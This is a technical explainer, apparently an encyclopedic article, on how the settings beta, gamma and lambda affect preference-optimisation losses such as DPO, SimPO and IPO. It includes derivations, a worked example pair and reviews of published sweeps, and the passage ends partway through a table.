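# Hyperparameter sensitivity in preference optimisation

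## Preference pairs, loss functions and their settings

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes answers like the chosen one more probable relative to answers like the rejected one. Preference optimisation usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. It is appealing partly because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

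Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method, trains a model by minimising a loss function. This function contains a number called beta, which practitioners choose before training. Later variants add a reward margin (gamma) or a weight on an extra SFT loss (lambda). Practitioners call these numbers hyperparameters, or settings, to distinguish them from the model's weights, which are learned during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented DPO as a method that needs no significant tuning. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, called tuning crucial for all preference optimisation methods, including DPO, and suspected that earlier comparisons had suffered from too little tuning.

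### Where the pairs come from

In the original method, a model that has just finished SFT writes two answers to each prompt, and human labellers choose the one they prefer. Other models now do much of the labelling. In some experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the model they were about to train, rated them with a small scoring model, and kept the highest-rated answer as chosen and the lowest-rated as rejected.

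*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the developers of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, built 125,000 of their preference pairs. The chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. The label depends only on which model wrote the answer. The two answers in such a pair probably differ a lot in quality, which makes the pairs high-gap data, while two samples from one competent model will often be low-gap.

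### From rewards to the DPO loss

Learning from pairs requires some assumption about how the labels arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every answer y a hidden score, the reward r(y), and makes the labeller's choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r(y1)) / [exp(r(y1)) + exp(r(y2))] = sigmoid(r(y1) − r(y2))

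The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Here z is the difference between the two rewards, so equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and the derivation below depends on that.

Before DPO, the standard approach was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fitted a separate reward model to the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to find a policy (the language model in training) whose answers earn high reward. Reward alone makes a poor target, because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

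maximise: average reward − beta × KL(policy, reference)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log(policy(y) / ref(y)) over answers sampled from the policy, and is zero when the two distributions are identical. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the KL penalty is also meant to preserve variety and stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

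DPO aims at the same optimum with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Write out the KL term and divide the whole objective by −beta. Maximising it is then the same as minimising the policy's average of

log(policy(y) / ref(y)) − r(y) / beta = log( policy(y) / [ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta)] )

The square bracket holds the reference model's probability for each answer, scaled according to its reward. These scaled numbers do not add up to one, so divide them by their total, Z. The quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between the policy and this rescaled distribution, minus log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is

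best(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

A lower beta is intended to let the policy favour higher-reward answers more strongly. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by one point, the best policy is about 2.7 times as likely to give the better answer as the worse one at beta 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at beta 0.1.

Computing Z is hopeless in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

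r(y) = beta × log(best(y) / ref(y)) + beta × log Z

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model, where only differences count. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and the awkward term cancels. What is left depends on one quantity, for which Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, uses the symbol Delta:

Delta = [log policy(chosen) − log policy(rejected)] − [log ref(chosen) − log ref(rejected)]

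The model's probability for the observed label is sigmoid(beta × Delta). Training tries to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over all pairs,

DPO loss = −log sigmoid(beta × Delta)

The derivation describes a policy that has reached the optimum, but real runs stop well before that. Kruzhilov shows that beta also changes the size of the training updates, so describing it only as a deviation penalty is incomplete.

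### One pair, worked through

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so it is negative and tends to fall as the answer gets longer. Suppose that partway through training one pair has the following values.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 100 | 80 |
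| Log-probability, policy | −90 | −88 |
| Log-probability, reference model | −100 | −80 |
| Change from the reference model | +10 | −8 |
| Policy's average per token | −0.9 | −1.1 |

Delta is 10 − (−8) = 18. At beta 0.1, the sigmoid of 1.8 is 0.86 and the DPO loss is 0.153. At beta 0.01, the sigmoid of 0.18 is 0.54 and the loss is 0.607. Before training, when the policy and reference model are the same, Delta is zero and the loss is 0.693 at any beta. Judged by the loss, the same policy therefore appears to have learned this pair almost fully at beta 0.1 but hardly at all at beta 0.01.

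The policy in the table still gives the rejected answer a higher total log-probability than the chosen one, −88 against −90. Delta measures only the change from the reference model, which favoured the rejected answer by 20. A large Delta also does not imply that the chosen answer has become more likely. If the chosen answer had fallen from −100 to −105 while the rejected one fell from −80 to −103, Delta would still be 18 and the loss would be identical. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert points to a DPO run on a small Olmo model in which the gap between the two answers widened while the chosen answer's log-probability drifted down.

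### SimPO and the general form

SimPO (simple preference optimisation), the method that Meng and colleagues proposed, drops the reference model. It also replaces an answer's total log-probability with its average per token, a step known as length normalisation. Their reasoning was that the average is closer to what guides a model when it generates text, whereas totals penalise long answers merely for being long. When they removed the normalisation, the trained models produced long and repetitive output. The other new element is the margin gamma:

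SimPO loss = −log sigmoid(beta × [average log-probability of chosen − average log-probability of rejected] − gamma)

For the worked pair, the difference in averages is −0.9 − (−1.1) = 0.2. With beta at 2 and gamma at 1, the sigmoid's argument is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and the loss is 1.04. With gamma at 0, the loss would be 0.51. The policy already ranks the pair correctly, but its lead of 0.4 is below the target of 1, so the loss stays high and training continues to widen the lead. In the SimPO experiments, the best values varied between models, much more for gamma than for beta.

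Many losses in this literature, though not all of them, fit one template:

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × gap − gamma) + lambda × SFT loss

The SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the chosen answer. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation), for example, includes this term in its loss.

| Method | What the gap is | Gap for the worked pair | Gamma | Lambda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Delta | 18 | 0 | 0 |
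| SimPO | Difference in average log-probability, no reference model | 0.2 | above 0 | 0 |
| CPO | Difference in total log-probability, no reference model | −2 | 0 | above 0 |

Beta sets how much a given gap between the preferred and rejected responses counts in the loss. In DPO, it is meant to act as a penalty for moving away from the reference model. SimPO's loss has no reference model, so "deviation penalty" is a loose name for beta there, and Meng and colleagues describe it as a constant that scales the reward difference.

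Gamma is the target margin by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's. It shifts the point where the loss equals 0.693 from a margin of zero to a margin of gamma. The loss keeps falling beyond that point, so training on a pair does not stop when the margin reaches gamma.

Lambda weights the SFT loss, which is added to keep the chosen answer's own probability from falling, since the sigmoid term alone does not prevent that. The effect of a given lambda depends on how the SFT loss is computed. For the worked pair, that loss is 90 if it is summed over tokens and 0.9 if it is averaged. With lambda set to 1, the SFT loss would be far larger than the preference term in the first case and about the same size in the second.

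The same letter can also weight different terms in different papers. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) puts lambda on the preference term instead of the SFT loss, so raising it shifts the balance towards the preference term.

### Searching for values and scoring the results

The usual way to choose settings is grid search, which means listing a few candidate values for each setting, training one model for every combination, and keeping the best. Three values each for beta, gamma and lambda require 27 runs, even without varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update.

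Much of the research on these losses scores models with AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo acts as the judge, comparing each answer with one it wrote itself, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. Because the judge favours long answers, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression that estimates the effect of length, then set that effect to zero to get the length-controlled win rate. Asking the baseline model to be concise or verbose moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%.

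MT-Bench has 80 questions, and a judge model grades each answer from 1 to 10. The benchmark separates methods poorly. In one comparison in the SimPO paper, using a Llama 3 base model, DPO and SimPO both scored 7.7 with GPT-4 as the judge, but their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 18.2% and 22.0%.

### Where such training is used in 2026

In 2024 the typical open recipe ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. DPO has largely dropped out of the leading open recipes since DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central in January 2025, according to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, also notes that developers often skip preference tuning when a program can check the outcome. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid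 model but not the best one, and that it helps most in recipes that train on the outputs of many other models.

DPO is still used in smaller and more economical projects. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter mathematics model, released in November, that had a short DPO stage of 140 updates, each on 128 pairs, between distillation (learning from a stronger model's outputs) and reinforcement learning. Commercial training services offer DPO too. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* guide advises customers to start with beta at 0.1. OpenAI's service also lets customers set beta, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used it to train GPT-4.1 mini at values from 0.05 to 2. Confusingly, the paper reports the reciprocal as beta, so a larger number means stronger preference pressure.

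Prignano and colleagues and *Olmo 3* (2025) both use a beta of 5, fifty times the starting value that Thinking Machines recommends. Most of that difference comes from their loss, a length-normalised DPO that keeps the reference model but divides each answer's change in log-probability by its number of tokens. For the worked pair, this reduces the gap from 18 to 10/100 + 8/80 = 0.2. Multiplying by a beta of 5 gives 1.0, and the loss is 0.31. Ordinary DPO would need a beta of about 0.056 to give the same loss on this pair, and a far smaller one on reasoning traces thousands of tokens long.

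## What beta controls

The usual account is that a smaller beta lets the policy move further from the reference model. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives a short proof of this for the best policy derived above. If b is 1/beta (the paper uses the letter beta for this inverse), then as b grows, the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference model changes at a rate of b times the variance of the reward. Neither factor can be negative, so lowering beta never brings the best policy closer to the reference.

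The account also works fairly well for reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, reports testing a range of KL coefficients in its reinforcement learning stage and finding that lower ones produced more divergence.

DPO has no separate KL term, and its loss often has no minimum at any finite Delta. Preference datasets normally hold one label per pair, and with a single label the loss keeps falling as Delta grows, whatever the value of beta. If many labellers voted on one pair and 75% preferred the same answer, the average loss over their votes would be lowest at Delta = log(0.75/0.25) / beta, which is 11 at beta 0.1 and 110 at beta 0.01, as the usual account predicts. With one label per pair, a run ends because the updates fade, the learning rate decays or the training budget runs out. How far the policy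 has moved by then depends partly on the size of the updates, which beta also changes.

### Two effects in one gradient

Each training update is based on the gradient, the slope of the loss. With respect to Delta, the slope of the DPO loss is

−beta × sigmoid(−beta × Delta)

The minus sign means that the loss falls as Delta rises, so training pushes Delta up. In the gradient, beta appears both as a multiplier in front and inside the sigmoid, where it sets how quickly the gradient shrinks as the policy learns a pair. For the worked pair, whose Delta is 18, a larger beta increases the gradient through the multiplier but reduces it through the sigmoid.

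| Beta | Size of slope at the start (Delta 0) | Sigmoid factor at Delta 18 | Size of slope at Delta 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.455 | 0.0046 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.142 | 0.0142 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.000000015 | 0.000000015 |

At beta 1, the pair's gradient weight starts a hundred times as large as at beta 0.01, but it is almost zero by the time Delta reaches 18. At beta 0.01, the weight starts small and has barely fallen by then. The middle of the three beta values gives the largest weight when Delta is 18.

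The sigmoid factor also sets how much weight each pair gets in training. A pair whose Delta is −18, meaning that the policy has moved the wrong way, gets about six times as much weight as the worked pair at beta 0.1, but only 1.2 times as much at beta 0.01. A higher beta therefore concentrates training on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong, including any that are mislabelled.

In Kruzhilov's statistical interpretation, labellers' choices contain random noise, and the beta inside the sigmoid equals the KL coefficient of the original objective divided by the scale of that noise. Very consistent labels correspond to a high beta and a sharp boundary at Delta = 0, and very noisy labels to a beta near zero. Only the ratio enters the loss, so a sweep over beta cannot separate the KL coefficient from the noise scale. The best beta also differs between low-gap and high-gap data, so beta-DPO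 adjusts beta during training.

The beta in front of the sigmoid is only a by-product of differentiating the loss. Its effect is easy to see in training logs. In Kruzhilov's runs, the average gradient at the first logged step was 4.1 millionths at beta 0.0005, 8.4 millionths at 0.001 and 16.4 millionths at 0.002, which is proportional to beta to within about 2%.

### Where training stops

Kruzhilov turns this into a simple model of how far a run gets. Assume that training on a pair effectively ends once the size of the slope drops below some tolerance, tau. This one number lumps together the noise in the updates, the decay of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting the slope equal to tau gives

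beta × sigmoid(−beta × Delta) = tau

1 + exp(beta × Delta) = beta / tau

stopping margin = (1/beta) × log(beta/tau − 1)

The slope is steepest at the start, where its size is beta/2. If beta is below 2 tau, the slope is already under the tolerance tau at the first step, so the policy hardly moves. Kruzhilov calls this region the dead zone.

Above it, the logarithm grows with beta while the factor 1/beta shrinks, so the stopping margin rises and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero, with v = beta/tau − 1, gives log v = 1 + 1/v. The solution is v ≈ 3.59, so the stopping margin peaks at about 0.28/tau when beta ≈ 4.6 tau.

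To test the model, Kruzhilov trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's dataset of about 36,000 human-labelled pairs. All the runs used the same learning rate and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the weights. Kruzhilov estimated the KL divergence by sampling eight answers to each of 256 validation prompts. The table lists some of the measurements alongside the stopping margins that the formula gives for tau = 0.0006.

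| Beta | Stopping margin from the formula | Measured mean Delta | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | none (dead zone) | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | none (dead zone) | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

Lowering beta increases divergence, as the usual account predicts, until beta reaches about 0.0025. Below that, lowering it further reduces divergence. At a beta of 0.0005, the policy has barely moved, although under the usual account it should have moved furthest there.

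The formula predicts the shape of the curve but not its height. The measured means are mostly about a third of the stopping margins, partly because the formula describes one idealised pair, while the measurements average over 1,920 varied ones. The formula also predicts no movement in the dead zone at beta 0.001, but the measured divergence there was higher than the 0.29 at beta 0.02.

This is not an independent test either, since tau comes from the same sweep. Kruzhilov got 0.00060 from the position of the peak and 0.00064 from the shape of the curve, and describes the agreement as a consistency check. All the experiments trained small adapters (added sets of weights) on models of 2.7 to 4 billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to full fine-tuning or larger models.

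In this sweep, the beta values people ordinarily use for DPO, from about 0.01 upwards, are all larger than the value at the peak. In that range, the usual account gives the correct direction for beta's effect. But the peak can move, because tau depends on the learning rate.

### The link with the learning rate

Under SGD, one update on a pair raises Delta by roughly

learning rate × g² × beta × sigmoid(−beta × Delta)

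where g measures how strongly Delta responds to changes in the weights. Training stalls when this rise gets lost in the noise. Tau is therefore the noise level divided by learning rate × g², and a lower learning rate means a higher tau. If the noise level and g stayed the same, cutting the learning rate tenfold would move the peak in the HelpSteer3 sweep from about 0.00275 to 0.0275. A beta of 0.01 would then fall inside the dead zone.

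Sweeping beta at a fixed learning rate also changes the product of the two. One way to avoid this is to raise the learning rate in proportion as beta falls, which keeps the product constant. In the simple model, the stopping margin is then proportional to 1/beta, with no dead zone or peak.

Runs matched in this way can be very hard to tell apart by their losses. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset with answers from many models, at two settings: beta 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001, and beta 0.02 with a learning rate of 0.0005. Each result is an average over four random seeds.

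| After six epochs | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation DPO loss | 0.5210 | 0.5219 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Length-controlled win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |

The two policies have nearly the same loss, but one has moved about three times as far from the reference model as the other, and its win rate is 14 points lower. The judge was Qwen2.5-14B, not GPT-4 Turbo, so these win rates are not comparable with most published ones. The policy that moved further also scored one or two points lower on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether answers follow instructions.

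The DPO loss depends on beta and Delta only through their product. A Delta of 100 at beta 0.01 and a Delta of 50 at beta 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. When learning rate × beta is held equal, the runs at these two betas settle at about the same value of beta × Delta, so the run with the smaller beta ends with a Delta about twice as large.

The losses sometimes differ more. On HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset, Kruzhilov compared two values of beta a factor of three apart, and the validation losses differed by up to 0.03. In a HelpSteer3 comparison between beta 0.05 and 0.1, the losses nearly coincided, but the divergence differed about tenfold. Whether or not the losses differ, picking beta by the lowest DPO loss is a mistake.

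Kruzhilov compares runs using a different validation loss, which fixes beta at 1 and leaves out the reference model. This loss measures how strongly each policy separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, but not whether the policy writes good answers. In the UltraFeedback comparison, it would probably rank the run with the larger margins higher, even though that run has the lower win rate. Validation loss can also be unreliable within a single run. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found that DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped, and that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one. Measuring the KL divergence and judging sampled answers both take more work, but they are more reliable.

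### How far AdamW removes the effect

Most language-model training uses AdamW instead of plain SGD. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its typical size, and divides one by the other. If beta multiplies every gradient, it multiplies both averages and cancels. The cancellation is not quite exact, because AdamW adds a small constant, epsilon, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Writing h for the gradient without its leading beta, the update is

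−learning rate × average of h / (typical size of h + epsilon/beta)

PyTorch, the standard library for training these models, sets epsilon to 0.00000001 by default, so the term epsilon/beta matters only when beta is tiny. Kruzhilov used the training logs to estimate the beta at which this term would halve the first updates. The estimates were about 0.00001 for a Mamba-2 model on HH-RLHF and 0.0000007 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback. Both thresholds fell as the gradients grew during training. AdamW runs on UltraFeedback were consistent with these estimates. Policies trained with a beta of 0.000001 or less stayed close to the reference model, while one trained at 0.001 clearly learned.

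Ordinary values of beta are at least about a thousand times larger than these thresholds, so the dead zone does not matter to most practitioners. It matters to those who use SGD or try extremely small values of beta, and perhaps to those who raise epsilon or clip gradients heavily, since both raise the threshold. AdamW does not remove beta from inside the sigmoid or make losses at different values of beta comparable.

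The usual account seems to hold in an AdamW sweep by Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*. They trained a small Qwen3 model on arithmetic problems it could already solve. The preference pairs came from the model's own judgements of which correct solution was better, and these agreed only weakly with a stronger judge. Before training, the model solved 10.6% of the harder test problems on a single attempt. With the learning rate and number of epochs fixed, DPO at beta 0.1 cut this to 5.1%, while beta 2 raised it to 12.8% and beta 5 to 13.6%. They attribute the need for a high beta to noisy labels. That is plausible, but they did not report how far each policy had moved, and even the best run scored below plain SFT on the same problems, which reached 14.6%.

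### A loss with the two effects separated

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the DPO loss by beta and shift it so that it equals zero when Delta is zero. The result is called the centred softplus loss:

centred loss = (1/beta) × log[(1 + exp(−beta × Delta)) / 2]

The rescaled DPO loss has a slope of −sigmoid(−beta × Delta), which is the DPO slope without the leading beta, so every run starts with a slope of −1/2. The same policy minimises both losses, because they differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. The stopping margin becomes (1/beta) × log(1/tau − 1), which always increases as beta falls. As beta approaches zero, the loss approaches −Delta/2, and training weights every pair equally, however well the policy has learned it. Kruzhilov found this limit less stable and does not recommend it as a default.

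Under SGD, the new loss gives the same updates as ordinary DPO if its learning rate is beta times as large. The experiments confirm this. On UltraFeedback, the centred versions of the two runs above reached length-controlled win rates of 49.4% and 63.4%, each within about a point of its DPO counterpart. On HelpSteer3, the centred loss averaged 55.5% over eight seeds and DPO averaged 54.7%, a difference well within the noise. Kruzhilov presents these results as a check on the algebra and does not claim that the new loss beats a carefully retuned DPO.

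The practical benefit under SGD is that changing beta no longer changes the size of the first updates. AdamW already cancels most of that effect, so the main benefit there is a more informative loss curve. In a shorter version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the ordinary losses overlapped, but the centred training losses ended at −17.5 for beta 0.01 and −9.0 for beta 0.02.

Beta still affects the centred loss, though it distorts it much less than it distorts the ordinary DPO loss. For the worked pair, the same policy has a centred loss of −5.4 at beta 0.1 and −8.6 at beta 0.01, so Kruzhilov's description of the centred losses as comparable across values of beta is a little too strong. Both beta and the learning rate still have to be chosen.

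### Summed and length-normalised losses

Published values of beta run from below 0.01 to 10, and much of that spread is a difference of units. Some experiments, such as those in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), use both the summed loss of standard DPO and the length-normalised loss described earlier. If both answers in a pair have n tokens, the two losses are identical when

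beta for the summed loss = beta for the length-normalised loss / n

A length-normalised beta of 5 then corresponds to the following values on the summed scale.

| Tokens in each answer | Equivalent beta on the summed loss |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 |

No single summed beta is equivalent to a length-normalised beta across a whole training run, because the equivalent value is higher for pairs with short answers and lower for pairs with long ones. If the two answers in a pair differ in length, the conversion is only approximate even for that pair. Prignano and colleagues chose the length-normalised loss to handle such pairs, since a summed margin reflects the difference in length as well as in quality.

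*Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), which describes Tulu 2, reports a beta of 0.1 with ordinary DPO. Tulu 2's successor, Tulu 3, used a beta of 5 with the length-normalised loss. After conversion, the two values are equal for answers of 50 tokens. For answers of 500 tokens, Tulu 3's beta is equivalent to 0.01, a tenth of Tulu 2's.

Later recipes kept to Tulu 3's scale for beta. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a study of training on pairs of answers from weak models, tried only 5 and 10, which correspond to 0.01 and 0.02 for 500-token answers. It combined them with four learning rates spanning a factor of ten. *Olmo 3* fixed beta at 5 for every model and varied the learning rate and the number of pairs, because performance improved with more training up to a point and then declined. In effect, it used the amount of training, rather than beta, to control how far the policy moved.

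For reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens, a beta of 5 corresponds to 0.0005, which is inside the dead zone of the HelpSteer3 sweep. That sweep used SGD, though, and with AdamW, 0.0005 would still be well above the thresholds Kruzhilov estimated.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* uses both beta scales. Its runs on full-length answers used the length-normalised loss with a beta of 5. Another set of runs, with every answer cut to 20 tokens, used standard DPO with betas from 0.04 to 1. The two setups are closer than they look, because at 20 tokens a length-normalised beta of 5 corresponds to a standard beta of 0.25, which is within that range.

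The scales are easy to mix up. Hiss and colleagues describe their best beta, 5, as consistent with Tulu 3 and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. But they list their loss only as "sigmoid", the usual name for the summed version. If that is what they used, a beta of 5 on a 200-token solution corresponds to 1,000 on Tulu 3's scale, and the numbers match only by coincidence.

There is little reason to expect a beta chosen for DPO to suit SimPO, because SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, whereas DPO sums them. On a 500-token answer, a beta of 0.1 in SimPO scales the log-probabilities as weakly as 0.0002 would in a summed loss. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) used a beta of 0.1 for DPO and most of its variants. When the researchers trained SimPO with that value for three epochs, performance collapsed, so they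 returned to SimPO's own scale, with a beta of 2.5, and trained for one epoch. Because they changed both settings, it is unclear how much of the collapse was due to beta.

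## The reward margin and why one value does not fit every dataset

In SimPO, beta scales the reward difference between two answers, and gamma, the reward margin, is the target for that difference. Other losses also have a margin, but users don't set it directly. In IPO (identity preference optimisation), a variant of DPO, the penalty setting determines the margin. DPO's margin comes from the reference model and differs from pair to pair.

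### SimPO's fixed gamma

Meng and colleagues took the idea of a reward margin from classifiers, where a larger margin between two classes usually helps a model generalise. As they increased gamma, the margin in SimPO, the trained model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Larger values also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen answers.

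The gradient suggests a reason. With respect to the gap in average log-probability, the slope of the SimPO loss is

−beta × sigmoid(gamma − beta × gap)

For a pair that the policy ranks badly, the sigmoid weight is already close to 1, so raising gamma hardly changes it. For a pair far beyond the margin, raising gamma by 1 multiplies the weight by almost 2.7. A higher gamma therefore mostly adds training on pairs the policy already ranks correctly.

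How much the margin matters depends on the model. The SimPO experiments used "Base" models, which Meng and colleagues put through SFT themselves, and "Instruct" models, which their developers had released as finished chat models. Setting gamma to zero cut the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-Base from 21.5% to 16.8%. It cut Mistral-Instruct's only from 32.1% to 30.9%, which is within the noise of the benchmark. The best gamma for Mistral-Instruct was 0.3, which is already close to zero.

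### IPO's target gap

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed IPO so that its loss has a minimum at a finite Delta. The DPO loss has no such minimum when each pair has only one label. They replaced the reward in the RLHF objective with the probability that people prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. That probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. They write the penalty's coefficient as tau instead of the beta used in earlier formulas.

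In the resulting loss, each pair counts twice, once in each order. With the chosen answer first, the target for Delta is 1/tau. With the rejected answer first, the target is zero. Averaging the two squared errors gives

½ × [(Delta − 1/tau)² + Delta²] = (Delta − 1/(2 tau))² + a constant

The loss is therefore lowest when Delta equals 1/(2 tau). A stronger penalty lowers this target, which is 5 at tau 0.1 and 50 at tau 0.01. The worked pair has a Delta of 18, so training at tau 0.1 would reduce it towards 5, whereas SimPO's loss does not push a large margin back down.

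Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with a few possible answers. In the simplest case there are two answers, the reference model gives each 50%, and people always prefer the first. IPO's best policy then gives the first answer 62% at tau 1 and 99.3% at tau 0.1, while DPO's approaches 100% at any setting. But on language models, Meng and colleagues found that IPO scored lower than SimPO in all four of their main setups. On Llama-3-Instruct, for example, IPO scored 35.6% and SimPO 44.7%.

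IPO sets its target relative to the reference model's margin, which causes trouble when that model ranks a pair incorrectly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with zero IPO loss ranks every pair correctly only if 1/(2 tau) is larger than the reference model's worst error. For the worked pair, the reference model favours the rejected answer by 20, so tau would have to be below 0.025. Every other pair would then get the same target of more than 20, even if a smaller one would be enough to rank it correctly.

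### The margin hidden in DPO

DPO's margin appears once the policy's terms and the reference model's terms are on separate sides:

beta × Delta = beta × [log policy(chosen) − log policy(rejected)] − beta × [log ref(chosen) − log ref(rejected)]

The first part is a reward difference like SimPO's, without the length normalisation. The second part stands where gamma stands in the SimPO loss, so

hidden margin = beta × [log ref(chosen) − log ref(rejected)]

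For the worked pair at beta 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (−100 + 80) = −2. The policy's own scaled gap is 0.1 × (−90 + 88) = −0.2, which is 1.8 above the margin, as before. Because the margin is negative, the pair can exceed it even though the policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability.

| Loss | Setting | Margin for the worked pair | Policy's gap on the same scale | Same margin for every pair? |
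|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | beta 2, gamma 1 | 1 | 0.4 | yes |
| IPO | tau 0.1 | 5 | 18 | yes |
| DPO | beta 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | no |

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of negative margins. Under the RLHF objective, the best policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers equals the reference model's gap plus a second term, the difference in true reward divided by beta. For the worked pair at beta 0.1, the best policy makes the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one only if its true reward is more than 2 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, at least 88% of labellers would then prefer the chosen answer.

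Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the reference model is good enough to meet this condition on every pair, which seems too strong. When the condition fails, the best RLHF policy also prefers the rejected answer, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods share an optimum whenever one exists, whether or not the condition holds.

Their warning about training is more persuasive. The gradient shrinks as Delta grows, and may become negligible before the policy has put the two answers in the right order. The worked pair changes order at a Delta of 20. At beta 0.1 the sigmoid factor there is 0.12, about a quarter of its starting value, so training can continue. At beta 0.5 it is 0.00005, and training has almost no further effect on the pair. Many pairs do seem to end up in the wrong order. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training,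 the policy gave the chosen answer the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

DPO also ties the size of the hidden margin to beta. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, points out that two reference models can rank every pair identically but differ in confidence. If the second model's log-probability gaps are twice as large, all the hidden margins double, and the worked pair's goes from −2 to −4. Cho would give the reference term its own coefficient. He calls it gamma, but it multiplies the reference gap instead of adding a fixed amount. He also argues that a policy starting as a copy of the reference model has almost nothing to learn. This is true of the simplified hinge loss he analyses, which is zero once a pair meets its margin, but not of ordinary DPO, whose gradient is steepest at the start.

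Adding a fixed gamma to DPO's hidden margin does not seem to help. In the SimPO experiments, it barely changed the win rate on Mistral-Base, which rose from 15.1% to 15.2%, and lowered it on Mistral-Instruct from 26.8% to 23.0%. Meng and colleagues think this is because DPO already has a margin for each pair.

### Why beta and gamma have to be tuned together

The argument of the sigmoid in the SimPO loss can be rewritten as

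beta × gap − gamma = beta × (gap − gamma/beta)

The ratio gamma/beta is the target lead in average log-probability per token. Doubling beta while leaving gamma alone halves this target and makes the loss steeper around it. Tuning gamma first and beta afterwards therefore undoes part of the first search. Searching over beta and the ratio avoids this because the target then stays fixed when beta changes.

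The ratio is also easier to interpret than gamma. A target lead of 0.5 means that the geometric mean probability of the chosen answer's tokens should be about 1.65 times that of the rejected answer's. The best settings Meng and colleagues found for their four main setups correspond to quite different targets. The last row is a later run on Llama-3-Instruct, v0.2, for which a stronger reward model labelled the pairs.

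| Model | Beta | Gamma | Gamma/beta | Target ratio of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
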